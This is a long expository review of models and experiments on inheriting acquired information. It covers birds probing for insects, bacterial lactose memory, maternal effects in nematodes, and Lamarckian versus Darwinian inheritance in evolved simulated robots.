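So far the population has responded to the environment only through selection. Suppose instead that each bird can sense, imperfectly, how deep the insects are this year. The bird could use this cue to adjust its own probing, which biologists call plasticity, or the cue could alter the genotype it passes to its chicks. Rivoire and Leibler gave the same cue to two populations, one that used it for plasticity and one that used it to alter the inherited genotype. They tuned the weights in each and compared their growth rates.

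Putting the cue into the genotype did better than plasticity when the environmental correlation was high, even though plasticity has the advantage that the bird uses the cue in the same conditions that produced it. When the cue goes into the genotype, it isn't used until the next generation, when the insects may have moved. Rivoire and Leibler found the same result in all eight combinations of noise they tried, with the variances of mutation, developmental noise and errors in the cue each set to either 1 or 10. The boundary between where each strategy did better shifted with the noise.

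Rivoire and Leibler argue that acquired information is worth transmitting if parents and offspring face similar enough conditions. That similarity removes the disadvantage of a delay but doesn't explain why transmission would be an advantage. Transmission probably helps because cues accumulate in the genotype. A plastic bird adjusts to a single noisy cue, and the adjustment is lost when it dies. A genotype that keeps part of its old value and adds part of each new cue averages cues over many generations, and this average is more accurate than any single cue if the optimum moves slowly.

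The comparison lets each population use the cue in only one way, whereas real organisms can combine these uses. *The Information Value of Non-Genetic Inheritance in Plants and Animals* describes simulations of seed germination and of locusts in which the organisms combined them. Under most conditions, the offspring relied mainly on their own surroundings, unless they were particularly bad at reading those surroundings.

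Plasticity can also make it more useful to copy a parent. In Kuijper and Hoyle's model with weak selection, positive maternal effects evolved in slowly changing environments only if mothers could adjust to their own conditions, because that brought their phenotypes closer to the optimum. Under strong selection, plasticity made copying less useful, because surviving mothers were already close to the optimum and offspring that could adjust for themselves had less need to copy them.

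### Combining an old reliable cue with a new noisy one

When offspring receive both an inherited value and a cue about their own conditions, the problem is how much weight to give each. Rivoire and Leibler solved this exactly for an extreme case, in which individuals survive only if they match the optimum perfectly and development adds no noise. Every surviving parent's genotype then equals the optimum of its own generation, so the genotype it passes on is a perfectly reliable cue to conditions one generation earlier.

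With no other cue, the best offspring genotype is *a* times the parent's, as in the partial copying rule, plus random variation with a variance of (1 − *a*²)σ². The best amount of variation equals the error that the rule can't remove, because only a population that covers the remaining possibilities will have survivors every time.

Now add a cue *y*, equal to the optimum that the offspring will meet plus an error with variance *e*². This differs from the cue in the comparison with plasticity, which reported the parent's conditions. Write *q*² for (1 − *a*²)σ², the error variance of a prediction from the parent alone. The best offspring genotype is then centred on

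(*e*²/(*e*² + *q*²)) × *a*γ + (*q*²/(*e*² + *q*²)) × *y*.

The weight on each source is proportional to the error of the other. Offspring should ignore the parent if the cue is exact, and copy a fraction *a* from the parent if the cue is too noisy to be useful.

For the birds, suppose the insects' depth has a standard deviation of 2 mm and a correlation of 0.8, so *q*² is 1.44. The parents survived at 13 mm, 3 mm above the average, which predicts 12.4 mm for the chicks. A cue suggests 11 mm. If the cue's error variance is also 1.44, the chicks should weight the two predictions equally and centre on 11.7 mm. The combined prediction then has a variance of 0.72, half that of either source alone, and the chicks should vary around that value with the same variance. If the cue's error variance is ten times as large, they should centre on about 12.3 mm instead.

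These weights are the same as those of the Kalman filter, which engineers use for tasks such as guiding aircraft. The filter predicts a system's present state from its previous one and corrects the prediction with a new sensor reading, giving each a weight that depends on its error. Here the inherited genotype supplies the prediction and the cue supplies the reading. The correspondence is exact only in the extreme case, because in milder conditions survivors don't all match the optimum, and the population contains many genotypes rather than a single estimate.

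### What the mechanisms require

Rivoire and Leibler say their model can't fairly compare selection with direct use of a cue because it leaves out the resources each mechanism needs. Selection happens automatically whenever some individuals reproduce more than others. An organism can use a cue only if it has a sensor and a way to act on the reading, and changing the genotype requires further machinery. That machinery must pass reliably from parent to offspring, so accurate heredity has to exist before the inheritance of acquired characters can evolve. Adding these requirements to the model would introduce parameters that nobody knows how to set in general.

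Copying brings only a small gain under Colicchio and Herman's summer temperatures, so the machinery for it could do more harm than good even if it used few resources. Lacoste and colleagues mention a similar explanation for why some bacteria switch at random into a dormant state instead of sensing antibiotics. If exposure is rare, a sensor may use more resources than it saves.

*Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2015) does include such costs in its model of immunity. Infection reduces an individual's number of offspring, and protection lessens that loss but requires some upkeep even when the pathogen is absent. Offspring can inherit protection or acquire it by random change. The pathogen can also trigger its acquisition, as in the bacterial CRISPR system, but this has a further cost that rises with how readily it happens.

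Inheriting protection triggered by the pathogen was best against pathogens that appeared infrequently but then stayed for several generations. If a long-lasting pathogen was common, random acquisition and loss of protection did better, because the benefit of a triggered response no longer outweighed its extra fitness burden. If pathogens came and went within a generation, every individual in the best populations inherited the same defence, with no triggered acquisition. This defence either stayed fully active or needed almost no upkeep until an infection occurred.

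Mayer and colleagues think this may explain why bacteria inherit acquired immunity and vertebrates mostly don't. Bacteria reproduce about as fast as the viruses that attack them change, so a daughter cell is likely to meet the virus its parent survived. A particular strain seldom lasts a whole vertebrate generation. The exact boundaries depend on the fitness penalties that Mayer and colleagues chose. In small populations the boundaries blurred, and selection generally favoured adaptive immunity, which each individual has to build up for itself.

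## How long an acquired state should be remembered

A bacterium's inherited defence against a virus helps its descendants only while that virus is still around. Many other acquired states are also useful for a limited time. Something in the environment induces them, descendants inherit them for some generations after it has gone, and then they fade. *The adaptive advantage of phenotypic memory in changing environments* (Jablonka, Oborny, Molnár and colleagues, 1995) compared organisms that remember an induced phenotype with organisms whose genes fix their phenotype and with plastic organisms that adjust afresh in every generation. In randomly changing environments, the organisms with a memory could do better than even highly plastic ones.

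Plastic organisms can respond to the conditions they are in. Lachmann and Jablonka (1996), in *The Inheritance of Phenotypes*, give two requirements for memory to beat this plasticity. The conditions that favour a response must last longer than a generation, and the response must come with a harmful delay, either because the stimulus is rare or because the change takes a long time. Organisms that inherit the response avoid this delay, while plastic organisms go through it every generation.

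### Switching at random

Lachmann and Jablonka first worked out how long a state should last if the environment doesn't influence when it changes. In their model, two environments alternate every *T* generations (they write *n*), and each of two phenotypes suits one of them. For the birds, the phenotypes could be a bark habit and a litter habit. A chick hatches with its parent's habit or, with probability *m*, the other one, and it never learns a different habit. In the main example, a bird with the right habit has 1.1 young on average, and one with the wrong habit has 0.9.

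If no chick ever switches, each lineage is in the right state half the time and shrinks by about half a percent per generation. If half of all chicks switch, half the population is in the wrong state at any time and the population size stays constant. The best switching rate is between these two, at about 1/*T*.

The reason is easiest to see when conditions last long enough for selection to remove nearly all birds with the wrong habit. The survivors then descend mostly from lineages that switched once after each move of the insects and didn't switch again until the next. The probability of switching in one particular generation and in none of the other *T* − 1 is

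*m*(1 − *m*)^(*T* − 1),

which is largest at *m* = 1/*T*. At lower rates, too few birds switch when the insects move. At higher rates, too many give up the right habit while it is still useful. A habit that disappears with probability 1/*T* per generation lasts *T* generations on average, so the best memory is about as long as the conditions it suits. If one environment lasts longer than the other, the habit that suits it should last longer too.

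With a move every 20 generations, selection in the example isn't quite that thorough, and the best rate under the full equations is about 0.07 instead of 0.05. The population grows almost as fast at 0.05, by 2.0 percent per generation compared with 2.1 percent at the best rate. But a much lower rate can make a large difference. With a move every 27 generations, a population that switches at a rate of 0.05 grows by about 3 percent per generation, while one that switches at 0.001 slowly shrinks.

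Ordinary mutation rates, which Lachmann and Jablonka put between one in 10,000 and one in a trillion, are therefore far too low for environments that change every few dozen generations. They predict that biologists will often find unusual kinds of inheritance in organisms in such environments. They point to disease-causing bacteria, which often switch particular traits on and off at high rates. Some *Escherichia coli* that infect the urinary tract, for instance, switch the hair-like structures on their surface on and off through chemical marks at two sites on their DNA. Such cases fit the general prediction but don't test the figure of 1/*T*. To test it, Lachmann and Jablonka suggest changing how long conditions last and seeing whether the switching rate evolves to match.

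### Switching in response to the environment

In the second version of the model, the environment causes the switch. Birds with the right habit pass it on unchanged, and each chick of a bird with the wrong habit has some probability of hatching with the right one. A higher probability is always better. The acquired state no longer has to fade by itself, because new conditions end it.

Random switching is a poor substitute for this response because it also makes birds with the right habit lose it. With a move every 20 generations, the best random rate gives the same growth as a response that corrects only 5.5 percent of wrong habits per generation. By the same equations, growth rises from 2.1 percent per generation to 3.9 percent if the response corrects 10 percent of wrong habits, and to 8.0 percent if it corrects 50 percent.

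### Resetting marks between generations

Animals and plants have a reason not to pass on every acquired state to their offspring. A liver cell's daughters are liver cells partly because they inherit epigenetic marks, chemical marks that affect gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. But an embryo has to produce every type of cell, so marks from its parents could interfere. Single-celled organisms don't have this conflict, as Shea, Pen and Uller (2011) note in *Three epigenetic information channels and their different roles in evolution*.

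Germ cells and early embryos erase many of these marks, but not always all. Incomplete erasure might be a failure of the machinery, but it can also be useful. *When is incomplete epigenetic resetting in germ cells favoured by natural selection?* (Uller, English and Pen, 2015) uses a simple model to show that passing on acquired marks prevents mismatches between phenotype and environment when the environment changes infrequently relative to the generation time and cues from both the mother and the offspring's own surroundings are unreliable.

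A variant of Lachmann and Jablonka's model shows why both conditions matter. Suppose each newborn has some probability of sensing its environment, in which case it immediately adopts the right phenotype. Otherwise, it either keeps its parent's phenotype (memory) or adopts one of the two phenotypes at random (complete resetting). The table gives the growth per generation, again assuming 1.1 offspring for the right phenotype and 0.9 for the wrong one.

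| Chance of sensing conditions | Complete resetting | Memory, change every 2 generations | Memory, change every 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

When conditions last 20 generations, memory adds about 4 percentage points of growth if newborns often miss the cue, but less than 1 point if they nearly always notice it. When conditions last two generations, memory slightly reduces growth at all three detection rates. A plastic organism with a perfect cue would gain nothing from memory, so the advantage Jablonka and colleagues found must depend on plasticity being imperfect.

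### Information from sensing and from survival

An inherited state can match current conditions for two reasons, which Shea, Pen and Uller call detection and selection. In detection, a parent sensed the conditions and passed on a signal. In selection, the parent sensed nothing but happened to have a phenotype that let it survive, and its survival is evidence that the phenotype was suitable.

Rivoire and Leibler's model combines both kinds of information in one inherited quantity. *Detection vs Selection*, by McNamara, Dall and colleagues, models them separately. Offspring receive genes, the mother's phenotype and a cue that she sensed as an adult, and combine these with a cue of their own. As the environment becomes more stable, offspring should give the mother's cue more weight, until it counts as much as an equally accurate cue of their own. Leimar and McNamara had found a similar effect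 of stability in an earlier model.

Genes work as a cue only if development uses them. If an animal's phenotype doesn't depend on a gene, selection doesn't act on that gene, and its frequency in the population doesn't reflect recent conditions. The more the phenotype depends on the gene, the more closely selection ties its frequency to the environment, and the more informative the gene becomes. McNamara and colleagues call this "use it or lose it". In their model, when offspring also had their own cue and the environment changed quickly, the best strategy was to ignore the genetic cue.

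The mother's phenotype, in contrast, worked much better combined with the offspring's own cue than either did alone. If offspring copy their mother perfectly and use nothing else, everyone soon has the same phenotype, so selection has no variation to act on and the mother's phenotype no longer contains any information about the environment. Such a memory stays useful only if new variation enters every generation. Errors in the offspring's own cues presumably supply it, while the cues also bring most of the population close to the optimum.

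### Constant and changing conditions

Those models find the best length of memory for a population that already has memory. *The evolutionary advantage of heritable phenotypic heterogeneity* (Carja and Plotkin, 2017) estimates how likely a gene variant that produces several phenotypes is to take over a population whose members all have the same phenotype. Offspring with the variant keep their parent's phenotype with probability *p*, the memory, and otherwise draw a new one at random. Carja and Plotkin chose the phenotypes so that the variant has no advantage on average. They simulated 10,000 populations for each setting, mostly with 1,000 individuals in each.

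In a constant environment, more memory was always better. Without memory, the variant's chance of taking over was indistinguishable from the one in 1,000 chance of a mutation with no effect. Carriers that happen to have a good phenotype leave more offspring, and with memory those offspring tend to keep it. If the original type has a fitness of 0.8 and the variant produces phenotypes with fitnesses of 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, Carja and Plotkin's formula gives the variant's lineage an advantage of about 1.5 percent with a memory of 0.5 and 7.9 percent with a memory of 0.9.

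In Rivoire and Leibler's model, a constant environment favours a germline barrier instead, but the population is already at the optimum. In Carja and Plotkin's model, the original type is stuck at a mediocre phenotype, and the variant can reach a better one. Memory is useful in constant conditions as long as the phenotype can still improve.

When two environments alternated, the best memory was intermediate, and it was longer when each environment lasted longer. It hardly depended on the population size or on how different the phenotypes were. With only two phenotypes, the best switching rate was close to the one derived for infinitely large populations, which is again about 1/*T*. Half of all random draws in that case return the parent's phenotype, so switching once in 20 generations corresponds to a memory of 0.9. With many phenotypes, the best switching rate was consistently higher. Carja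 and Plotkin think this is because a change of phenotype is then usually less drastic.

Memory can also determine whether a population survives. In *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* (2019), Carja and Plotkin simulated populations in which deaths outnumber births after a sudden change. If the variant first appears with a helpful phenotype, more memory always makes rescue more likely. If it first appears with a harmful one, an intermediate memory is best, because the lineage has to switch to the helpful phenotype before it dies out and then keep it.

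### Bacteria between two sugars

Lambert and Kussell (2014), in *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, measured how much memory benefits real cells. They grew *E. coli* in tiny chambers and switched the sugar between glucose and lactose, as often as every few minutes. Cells need certain proteins to digest lactose, and they normally make them only when lactose is present. On the first switch to lactose, growth stopped for about 35 minutes and took 55 minutes to recover fully, which was most of a generation of about an hour. Adjusting back to glucose took only about 5 minutes.

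When glucose and lactose alternated every four hours, only the first switch to lactose paused growth. Lambert and Kussell then varied how long cells stayed on glucose between two exposures to lactose. After four hours on glucose, the cells still resumed growth without a pause. Longer periods led to longer pauses, and after 12 hours the pause was about as long as in cells never exposed to lactose.

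The memory consists of the proteins themselves, which break down very slowly. Each daughter cell inherits half of them, so their concentration halves about once per generation. In Lambert and Kussell's mathematical model, a fully adapted cell has about 1,000 times as much of the main lactose-digesting enzyme as an unadapted one. Ten halvings reduce the concentration by a factor of 1,024, which is consistent with their estimate that the memory is gone after 10 to 12 generations. They conclude that the memory helps when conditions change every 1 to 10 generations.

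A different kind of memory helps with faster changes. After a short pulse of lactose, the measured amount of protein kept rising for about 40 minutes. Some of this was a delay in the fluorescent label, but for at least 20 minutes, leftover molecules inside the cell kept the genes switched on. In the model, cells with this "response memory" digested up to twice as much lactose when the sugars alternated within a generation.

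The experiment supports Lachmann and Jablonka's requirement of a harmful delay. It doesn't test whether memory evolves to match the environment, because this memory lasts until the proteins are diluted, however often the sugars change. Lambert and Kussell suggest that evolution could adjust how long the memory lasts by changing how much protein cells make, though making unneeded protein slows growth. Unlike a bird with the bark habit, which does badly in a litter year, a bacterium that still contains lactose proteins can grow on glucose, so it can keep the old state until lactose returns.

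### Worms with and without oxygen

The evidence that animals and plants prepare their offspring for expected conditions is weak. *Weak evidence for anticipatory parental effects in plants and animals*, by Uller, Nakagawa and English, combined experiments that varied the conditions of both parents and offspring, and found only weak support. *Nongenetic inheritance and multigenerational plasticity in the nematode C. elegans*, a review of research on a roundworm, finds important shortcomings in many studies that claim such effects.

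Dey, Proulx and Teotónio (2016), in *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects*, instead let parental effects evolve in *C. elegans* under controlled conditions. Eggs developed either in normal air or without oxygen. In the ancestral population, the lack of oxygen halved the share of eggs that hatched, whatever the mother had experienced. To survive without oxygen, an embryo needs glycogen, an energy store that it gets from its mother. The worms grew up in high salt, and to cope with the salt, mothers must use resources that could otherwise become glycogen.

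Sixteen populations of about 10,000 worms each evolved for 60 generations, with no oxygen in half of the generations. In four "predictable" populations, conditions changed in 95 percent of generations. In eight "unpredictable" ones, they changed in 54 percent, so a mother's conditions barely predicted her offspring's. The last four had 30 generations without oxygen, followed by 30 with it.

The predictable populations evolved a maternal effect. Their embryos hatched without oxygen more often than ancestral embryos did, but only if their mothers had hatched in normal air. These mothers also put more glycogen into their eggs than mothers that had hatched without oxygen. This agrees with the copying rule for negatively correlated conditions, under which offspring should start on the opposite side of the average from their parents. The evolved populations also did better than their ancestors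 after two generations in a row in normal air, but worse after two without oxygen. Dey and colleagues calculate that the evolved populations would outdo the ancestors in a wide range of fluctuating sequences, except those made up mostly of generations without oxygen.

The populations that spent 30 generations without oxygen also adapted, but through changes that didn't depend on the mother's conditions. That fits the expectation that parents' experience is of little use when conditions stay the same.

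The populations in unpredictable conditions did not evolve as theory predicts. If a mother can't tell what her offspring will face, she should spread the risk by varying how much glycogen she gives each one. In Dey and colleagues' simulations of such conditions, a gene variant that does this reached a frequency of 91 percent within 60 generations. But in the actual populations, variation within broods did not increase and fitness did not improve, although they had kept as much genetic variation as the others. Further simulations suggest this is partly because a new variant that spreads the risk is only about a tenth as likely to take over as one that responds to the mother's conditions.

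The positive result may not be general either. Dey and colleagues describe a similar experiment on a related species, *C. remanei*, in which larvae experienced a heat shock every other generation. That species started with a parental effect on heat survival and lost it within about 20 generations. *C. remanei* has separate males and females, so parents and offspring aren't genetically identical, and conflicts of interest between them may have mattered more than in the *C. elegans* populations, which reproduced almost entirely by self-fertilisation.

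### Memory that takes time to form

In these experiments and models, a single generation is enough to establish a memory, but the worm *Pristionchus pacificus* needs longer. It develops either a narrow mouth for eating bacteria or a wide one that also lets it kill other worms. In the strain that Quiobe, Kalirad and Sommer (2026) studied in *The logic of transgenerational inheritance in a nematode worm*, about 30 percent of worms develop the wide mouth on standard laboratory food. On a bacterium from the worm's natural habitat, all of them develop it from the first generation. Descendants returned to the standard food keep the raised tendency only if their ancestors ate the natural bacterium for five generations or more. It then lasts for at least three generations.

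Quiobe and colleagues tested whether shorter exposures add up. They fed worms the natural bacterium in blocks of one to five generations, with one generation on standard food between blocks. Memory didn't build up with blocks of one, two or four generations, however many times the researchers repeated them, and blocks of three gave only a hint of a buildup. With blocks of five, the memory was stronger after the second block than after the first. Each generation descended from a single worm, so selection among worms can't explain the result.

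A threshold like this could be useful because conditions that have already lasted five generations may be more likely to continue than conditions that have just begun. The 1/*T* rule leaves this out, since in its model a state's chance of disappearing doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. But the worms may be responding to the total dose of vitamin B12, the bacterial substance that triggers the inheritance, rather than to time, since adding the vitamin made the memory form sooner.

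Selection can adjust the length of a memory only if individuals differ genetically in how long they remember. Frejacques, Saglio and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific variation in the duration of epigenetic inheritance*, found such differences among wild strains of *C. elegans*. They inserted a gene for a fluorescent protein into eight strains and the standard laboratory strain, silenced it for two generations, and measured how long the descendants stayed dark. In the laboratory strain, all worms glowed again by the third or fourth generation. Three wild strains passed on almost no silencing, while two stayed silenced for longer than the laboratory strain. Copying a natural mutation from one of the strains with short memories into the laboratory strain shortened its memory, so at least part of the difference is genetic. If the 1/*T* rule applies to these worms, strains with longer memories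 should come from places where conditions last for more generations.

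## Conflicting demands and the ability to sense them

How long conditions last can't fully explain when inherited learning helps, because simulations have produced conflicting results even where conditions change quickly. In the older simulations, inherited learning did badly. Paenke, Sendhoff and colleagues (2007) concluded in *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments* that it can leave a population less prepared for later changes, and Sasaki and Tokoro's networks adapted best when they inherited no learning. Researchers who evolve simulated robots, however, have kept finding that it helps.

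In this kind of work, a program breeds robot bodies, and each new body has to learn a controller, the set of numbers that turns its sensor readings into movements. De Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026), in *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, had robots catch a box that fell from a different position each time and then carry it. Despite the changing position, robots that started from the controllers their parents had learned did better than those that started from the ones their parents were born with. The researchers noted that this result disagreed with work outside robotics and left the cause open.

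### Robots on flat and rugged ground

In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024) evolved robots on ground that switched between flat and rugged. Each robot had up to ten modules, some of them hinges, and was given 60 seconds to reach two targets in turn. Each newborn made 280 attempts to improve its controller. Offspring inherited a mutated copy of their parent's controller, either the one it had learned (Lamarckian) or the one it was born with (Darwinian).

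Each population had 50 robots and produced 25 offspring per generation for 30 generations. The ground stayed the same throughout, changed every ten generations or changed every five, and in each case it started either flat or rugged. Luo and colleagues ran both kinds of inheritance ten times on each of these six schedules.

The Lamarckian robots had higher fitness on all six. Their lead was most striking where the ground started rugged and changed every five generations, and there their average fitness was about 33 percent higher at the end. When flat ground became rugged, their fitness dropped suddenly and recovered in the next generation. The Darwinian robots' fitness declined for another generation or two and then recovered only with difficulty. A change from rugged to flat caused no noticeable drop in fitness in either population.

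This doesn't refute the older simulations. Thirty generations is very short, and Sasaki and Tokoro's Darwinian networks needed about 1,000 generations to overtake the Lamarckian ones in their first experiment. More importantly, a way of walking that works on rugged ground also works on flat ground, so the old and new demands hardly conflict. Luo's robots also didn't have to learn where to go, because a built-in rule turned them towards the target by slowing the joints on one side. The inherited gait would still have been useful wherever the targets were.

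Robots also inherit knowledge of how to move a particular body, which the older simulations did not include. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, traced the advantage of Lamarckian robots to newborns whose inherited controllers matched their bodies better. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics*, found that inheritance mainly helped offspring whose bodies resembled their parents'. Bodies change only a little from parent to offspring, so this knowledge usually stays useful even when the ground changes.

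### Separating conflict from change

In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen tried to explain the disagreement. They proposed that inherited learning does worse only if the change makes old behaviour harmful and the robot also can't tell which behaviour it now needs.

The experiments used soft robots, which move by expanding and contracting some of their blocks. Each population of 100 robots evolved for 100 generations, with 20 runs for each setting. Each robot had 50 attempts of 500 time steps to learn to travel as far as possible in the required direction, and its best attempt determined its fitness.

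The robots used one of two learning methods. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier attempts to estimate how well untried controllers would do and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries a controller whose estimate is either good or very uncertain, so it explores widely. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller step by step according to the reward it brings, so it is better at refining a controller than at finding a completely different one.

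What offspring received depended on both the learning method and the kind of inheritance:

- With Lamarckian inheritance and Bayesian optimisation, they received eight of their parent's best controllers as starting points for their own search.
- With Lamarckian inheritance and reinforcement learning, they received the controller from their parent's best attempt. They did not receive the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during learning, because its structure depends on the body.
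- With Darwinian inheritance, they received the 321 numbers that made up their parent's controller at birth, each with a small random change. This was the same for both learning methods.

With Bayesian optimisation, Lamarckian newborns started from eight controllers and Darwinian newborns from only one. This could explain some of the Lamarckian advantage, but not all of it, because the pattern was the same with reinforcement learning, where each newborn inherited a single controller.

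### Rugged ground that keeps changing

The first setting was a rugged track with 100 positions. After a flat start, the ground could rise or fall by one unit or stay level at each position, but it could rise or fall only after a level step. In each new generation, the program redrew some proportion of these height changes at random. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen compared four proportions, including zero.

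Lamarckian robots did better at every proportion, with both learning methods. Their lead was largest when the ground didn't change, so change made what they inherited less useful. But inheriting it never put them at a disadvantage, presumably because a robot that has learned to cross one set of bumps can cross most others.

The amount of change in the surroundings is a poor guide to how much harm inheritance will do, because two tracks can be entirely different, with no correlation between generations, and still require nearly the same gait. The harm depends on how the parent's behaviour would score in the offspring's conditions, compared with the behaviour the offspring would otherwise start from. A change is compatible if the parent's behaviour scores better and conflicting if it scores worse.

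### A goal that reverses

To test a conflicting change, the researchers put the robots on flat ground and reversed the goal every generation. If parents had to travel right, their offspring had to travel left, and moving the wrong way counted against them. The robots could not sense which way to go, so each had to find out by trying.

Now the Darwinian robots did better with both learning methods. A separate test shows the reason most clearly. The researchers gave each of ten evolved bodies ten random controllers and scored every combination in both directions. Without a sensor, a robot moves the same way whichever direction is rewarded, so its score for going left was always the negative of its score for going right. If an offspring is similar to its parent but rewarded for going the opposite way, a better inherited controller therefore takes it further in the wrong direction. Darwinian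 newborns started with controllers that scored about zero, so they had less to undo.

Reinforcement learning with Lamarckian inheritance performed worst of the four combinations. A robot using this method starts with a controller that moves it in the wrong direction, and has to adjust that controller gradually until the robot first stops and then turns around. Bayesian optimisation is affected less because it isn't tied to its starting points. Once the inherited controllers have scored badly, it can use those scores to avoid similar controllers and try very different ones in the robot's remaining attempts.

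A lineage without a sensor can also cope by starting from a controller that can quickly learn either direction. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) describes a method that searches directly for such starting points. On tasks that included running forward or backward, simulated animals trained this way performed well after two or three learning steps. Training one network on all the tasks and then adjusting it to the current task sometimes worked worse than starting from random weights.

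Evolution can also find such starting points, as it seems to have done for Sasaki and Tokoro's Darwinian networks. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) bred simulated cheetahs that had to run forward and backward in alternate episodes. When learning was not inherited, each cheetah returned to its inborn network before every episode, so selection favoured networks that learned both directions quickly. Fernando and colleagues argue that a related method, in which networks pass on what they have learned, does not favour such networks. Still, in their experiments each kind of inheritance did better on one of two sets of tasks.

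De Bruin's Darwinian robots may have evolved a little of this readiness to learn. Their scores of about zero at birth don't rule it out, since a controller that easily learns to move in either direction may not move well in either before learning.

### Adding a direction sensor

In the last setting, the goal still reversed every generation, but each controller had an extra sensor input that indicated the required direction. With this input, the Lamarckian robots again outperformed the Darwinian robots, for which the sensor made no difference. Reinforcement learning with Lamarckian inheritance, which had been the worst combination without the sensor, became the best.

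The researchers also measured how well inherited controllers worked before any learning. At first, these controllers failed after each reversal, just as they had without a sensor. After a few generations, newborn robots could move in the required direction, even though their parents had only ever moved in the opposite one. Robots using Bayesian optimisation began to make use of the sensor sooner because they explored more, but robots using reinforcement learning eventually travelled further.

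Each robot meets only one direction in its life, so its sensor reading never changes and it doesn't need a rule that covers both directions. A small calculation shows how such a rule can still build up over generations.

Let the goal be +1 for right and −1 for left, and suppose a robot's movement is

*a* + *bC*,

where *C* is the sensor reading, also +1 or −1. The number *a* is a fixed habit, and *b* is a response to the sensor. Each robot learns to move exactly as its goal requires, splitting the correction equally between *a* and *b*, and its offspring inherit both.

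The first robot is born with *a* and *b* at zero and has to go right. Learning raises both to 0.5, which gives a movement of 1. Its offspring has to go left. The inherited habit (*a*) pushes it right by 0.5 and the inherited response to the sensor (*b*) pushes it left by 0.5, so at birth it stands still instead of going the wrong way. To reach −1, it lowers *a* to 0 and raises *b* to 1. The habit is now gone, and the lineage follows the rule of going where the sensor points. The table shows how far each newborn's movement is from its goal.

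| Generation | Goal | Learning not inherited | Learning inherited, no sensor | Learning inherited, with sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | left | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A controller with more than 300 numbers takes longer to learn the rule, and most random controllers won't contain it. When the researchers repeated their test of ten bodies and 100 random controllers with the sensor connected, most combinations that moved well to the right still moved badly to the left, but a few moved well in both directions. Lineages with such controllers do well in every generation, so selection helps spread the rule once learning has produced it.

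The calculation also suggests why the sensor was useless to the Darwinian robots. A robot that starts from scratch and always has to go right learns equally well with or without a sensor that always reads "right". What it learns is lost when it dies, so no descendant can combine it with what a robot going left would learn.

### When genes acquire the rule

Selection can produce such a rule without any inherited learning. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) simulated organisms whose phenotype followed the same equation, *a* + *bC*, in which genes set *a* and *b*. Each of the ten possible conditions had its own cue and best phenotype. Responding to cues lowered fitness slightly, so in any one condition a fixed phenotype of the right value was better.

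The population evolved the correct response to all ten cues when conditions changed every generation, but not when they changed every 4,000 generations on average. In the slower case, the response to cues improved at first after each change, as the population approached its new optimum. Selection then removed the response because a fixed phenotype worked as well and avoided the penalty, leaving the population unprepared for the next change.

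Making mutations a hundred times smaller restored the rule even when conditions changed slowly, because the population no longer had time to lose it. Rago and colleagues got the same results with only one lineage at a time, so competition between lineages with and without the rule can't explain them. They conclude that populations keep a general rule if they accumulate little genetic change in each set of conditions.

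De Bruin's Darwinian robots had only 100 generations to evolve their much larger controllers, so the sensor might have helped them eventually. Rago's result is also a reason for caution about the Lamarckian robots. Inherited learning lets a lineage change a great deal in one generation. If the goal stayed the same for thousands of generations and responding to the sensor carried a penalty, a Lamarckian lineage could replace its sensor-based rule with a fixed habit sooner than a Darwinian one. The experiment didn't test this because the robots' goal reversed every generation.

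### Less regular changes and less reliable sensors

Reversing the goal every generation is the worst schedule for a robot that inherits a habit, because its parent's direction is always wrong. If the goal reversed every ten generations, the inherited direction would be right nine times out of ten, and inheritance might well help without a sensor, as it did at long intervals in Paenke's simulations. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen didn't vary the interval, so their experiment can't show how long it must be for inheritance to help more than it hurts.

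The schedule is also perfectly regular. The researchers call the change unpredictable because the robot can't sense it, but a lineage that could copy the grandparent instead of the parent would be right every time. Living things can exploit this kind of regularity. Worms that Dey and colleagues bred under near-perfect alternation evolved to do so, with the mother's conditions in effect serving as the sensor.

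The direction sensor was never wrong, which matters because a newborn in the calculation above does whatever its most recent ancestor with the same reading learned to do. One false reading therefore misleads two robots. The first starts in the wrong direction and learns to do the opposite of what its sensor indicates. Its offspring, which gets the same reading with the opposite goal, inherits that lesson. If the sensor is wrong in one generation out of ten, about 80 percent of newborns start in the right direction. If it's wrong in three out of ten, only 47 percent do, and the lineage would be better off inheriting nothing.

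Much of this damage depends on the assumption that each robot learns its task completely and passes on everything it learned. If each generation changed the inherited numbers only a little, the lineage would average over many readings and respond less to a poor sensor, much as the best offspring in Rivoire and Leibler's model give less weight to a noisy cue.

The advantage of inheritance probably also depends on the limit of 50 attempts. In the earlier study of social learning, de Bruin and colleagues compared robots with the same bodies, some learning from scratch and others starting with controllers found in previous learning. The robots that started with those controllers did better early on, but the others caught up over many more attempts.

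All three settings involved travelling along a line. The conflict between left and right is unusually simple because one input with two values can resolve it. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen suggest testing changes that require different bodies. A sensor might help much less with such changes, because a robot that can detect that it needs longer legs still can't grow them during its life.

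## When what is passed on is damage

The simulated robots could pass on a good way of walking but not a worn joint, because the program gave every newborn an undamaged body. Living parents take in poisons, suffer injuries and grow old, and some of the effects may reach their offspring. Bonduriansky, Crean and Day (2012), in *The implications of nongenetic inheritance for evolution in changing environments*, reviewed models of inherited acquired states, including those by Paenke and by Lachmann and Jablonka. All of these models assumed that what parents pass on is useful, or might be. Experiments suggest that parents can pass on illness too.

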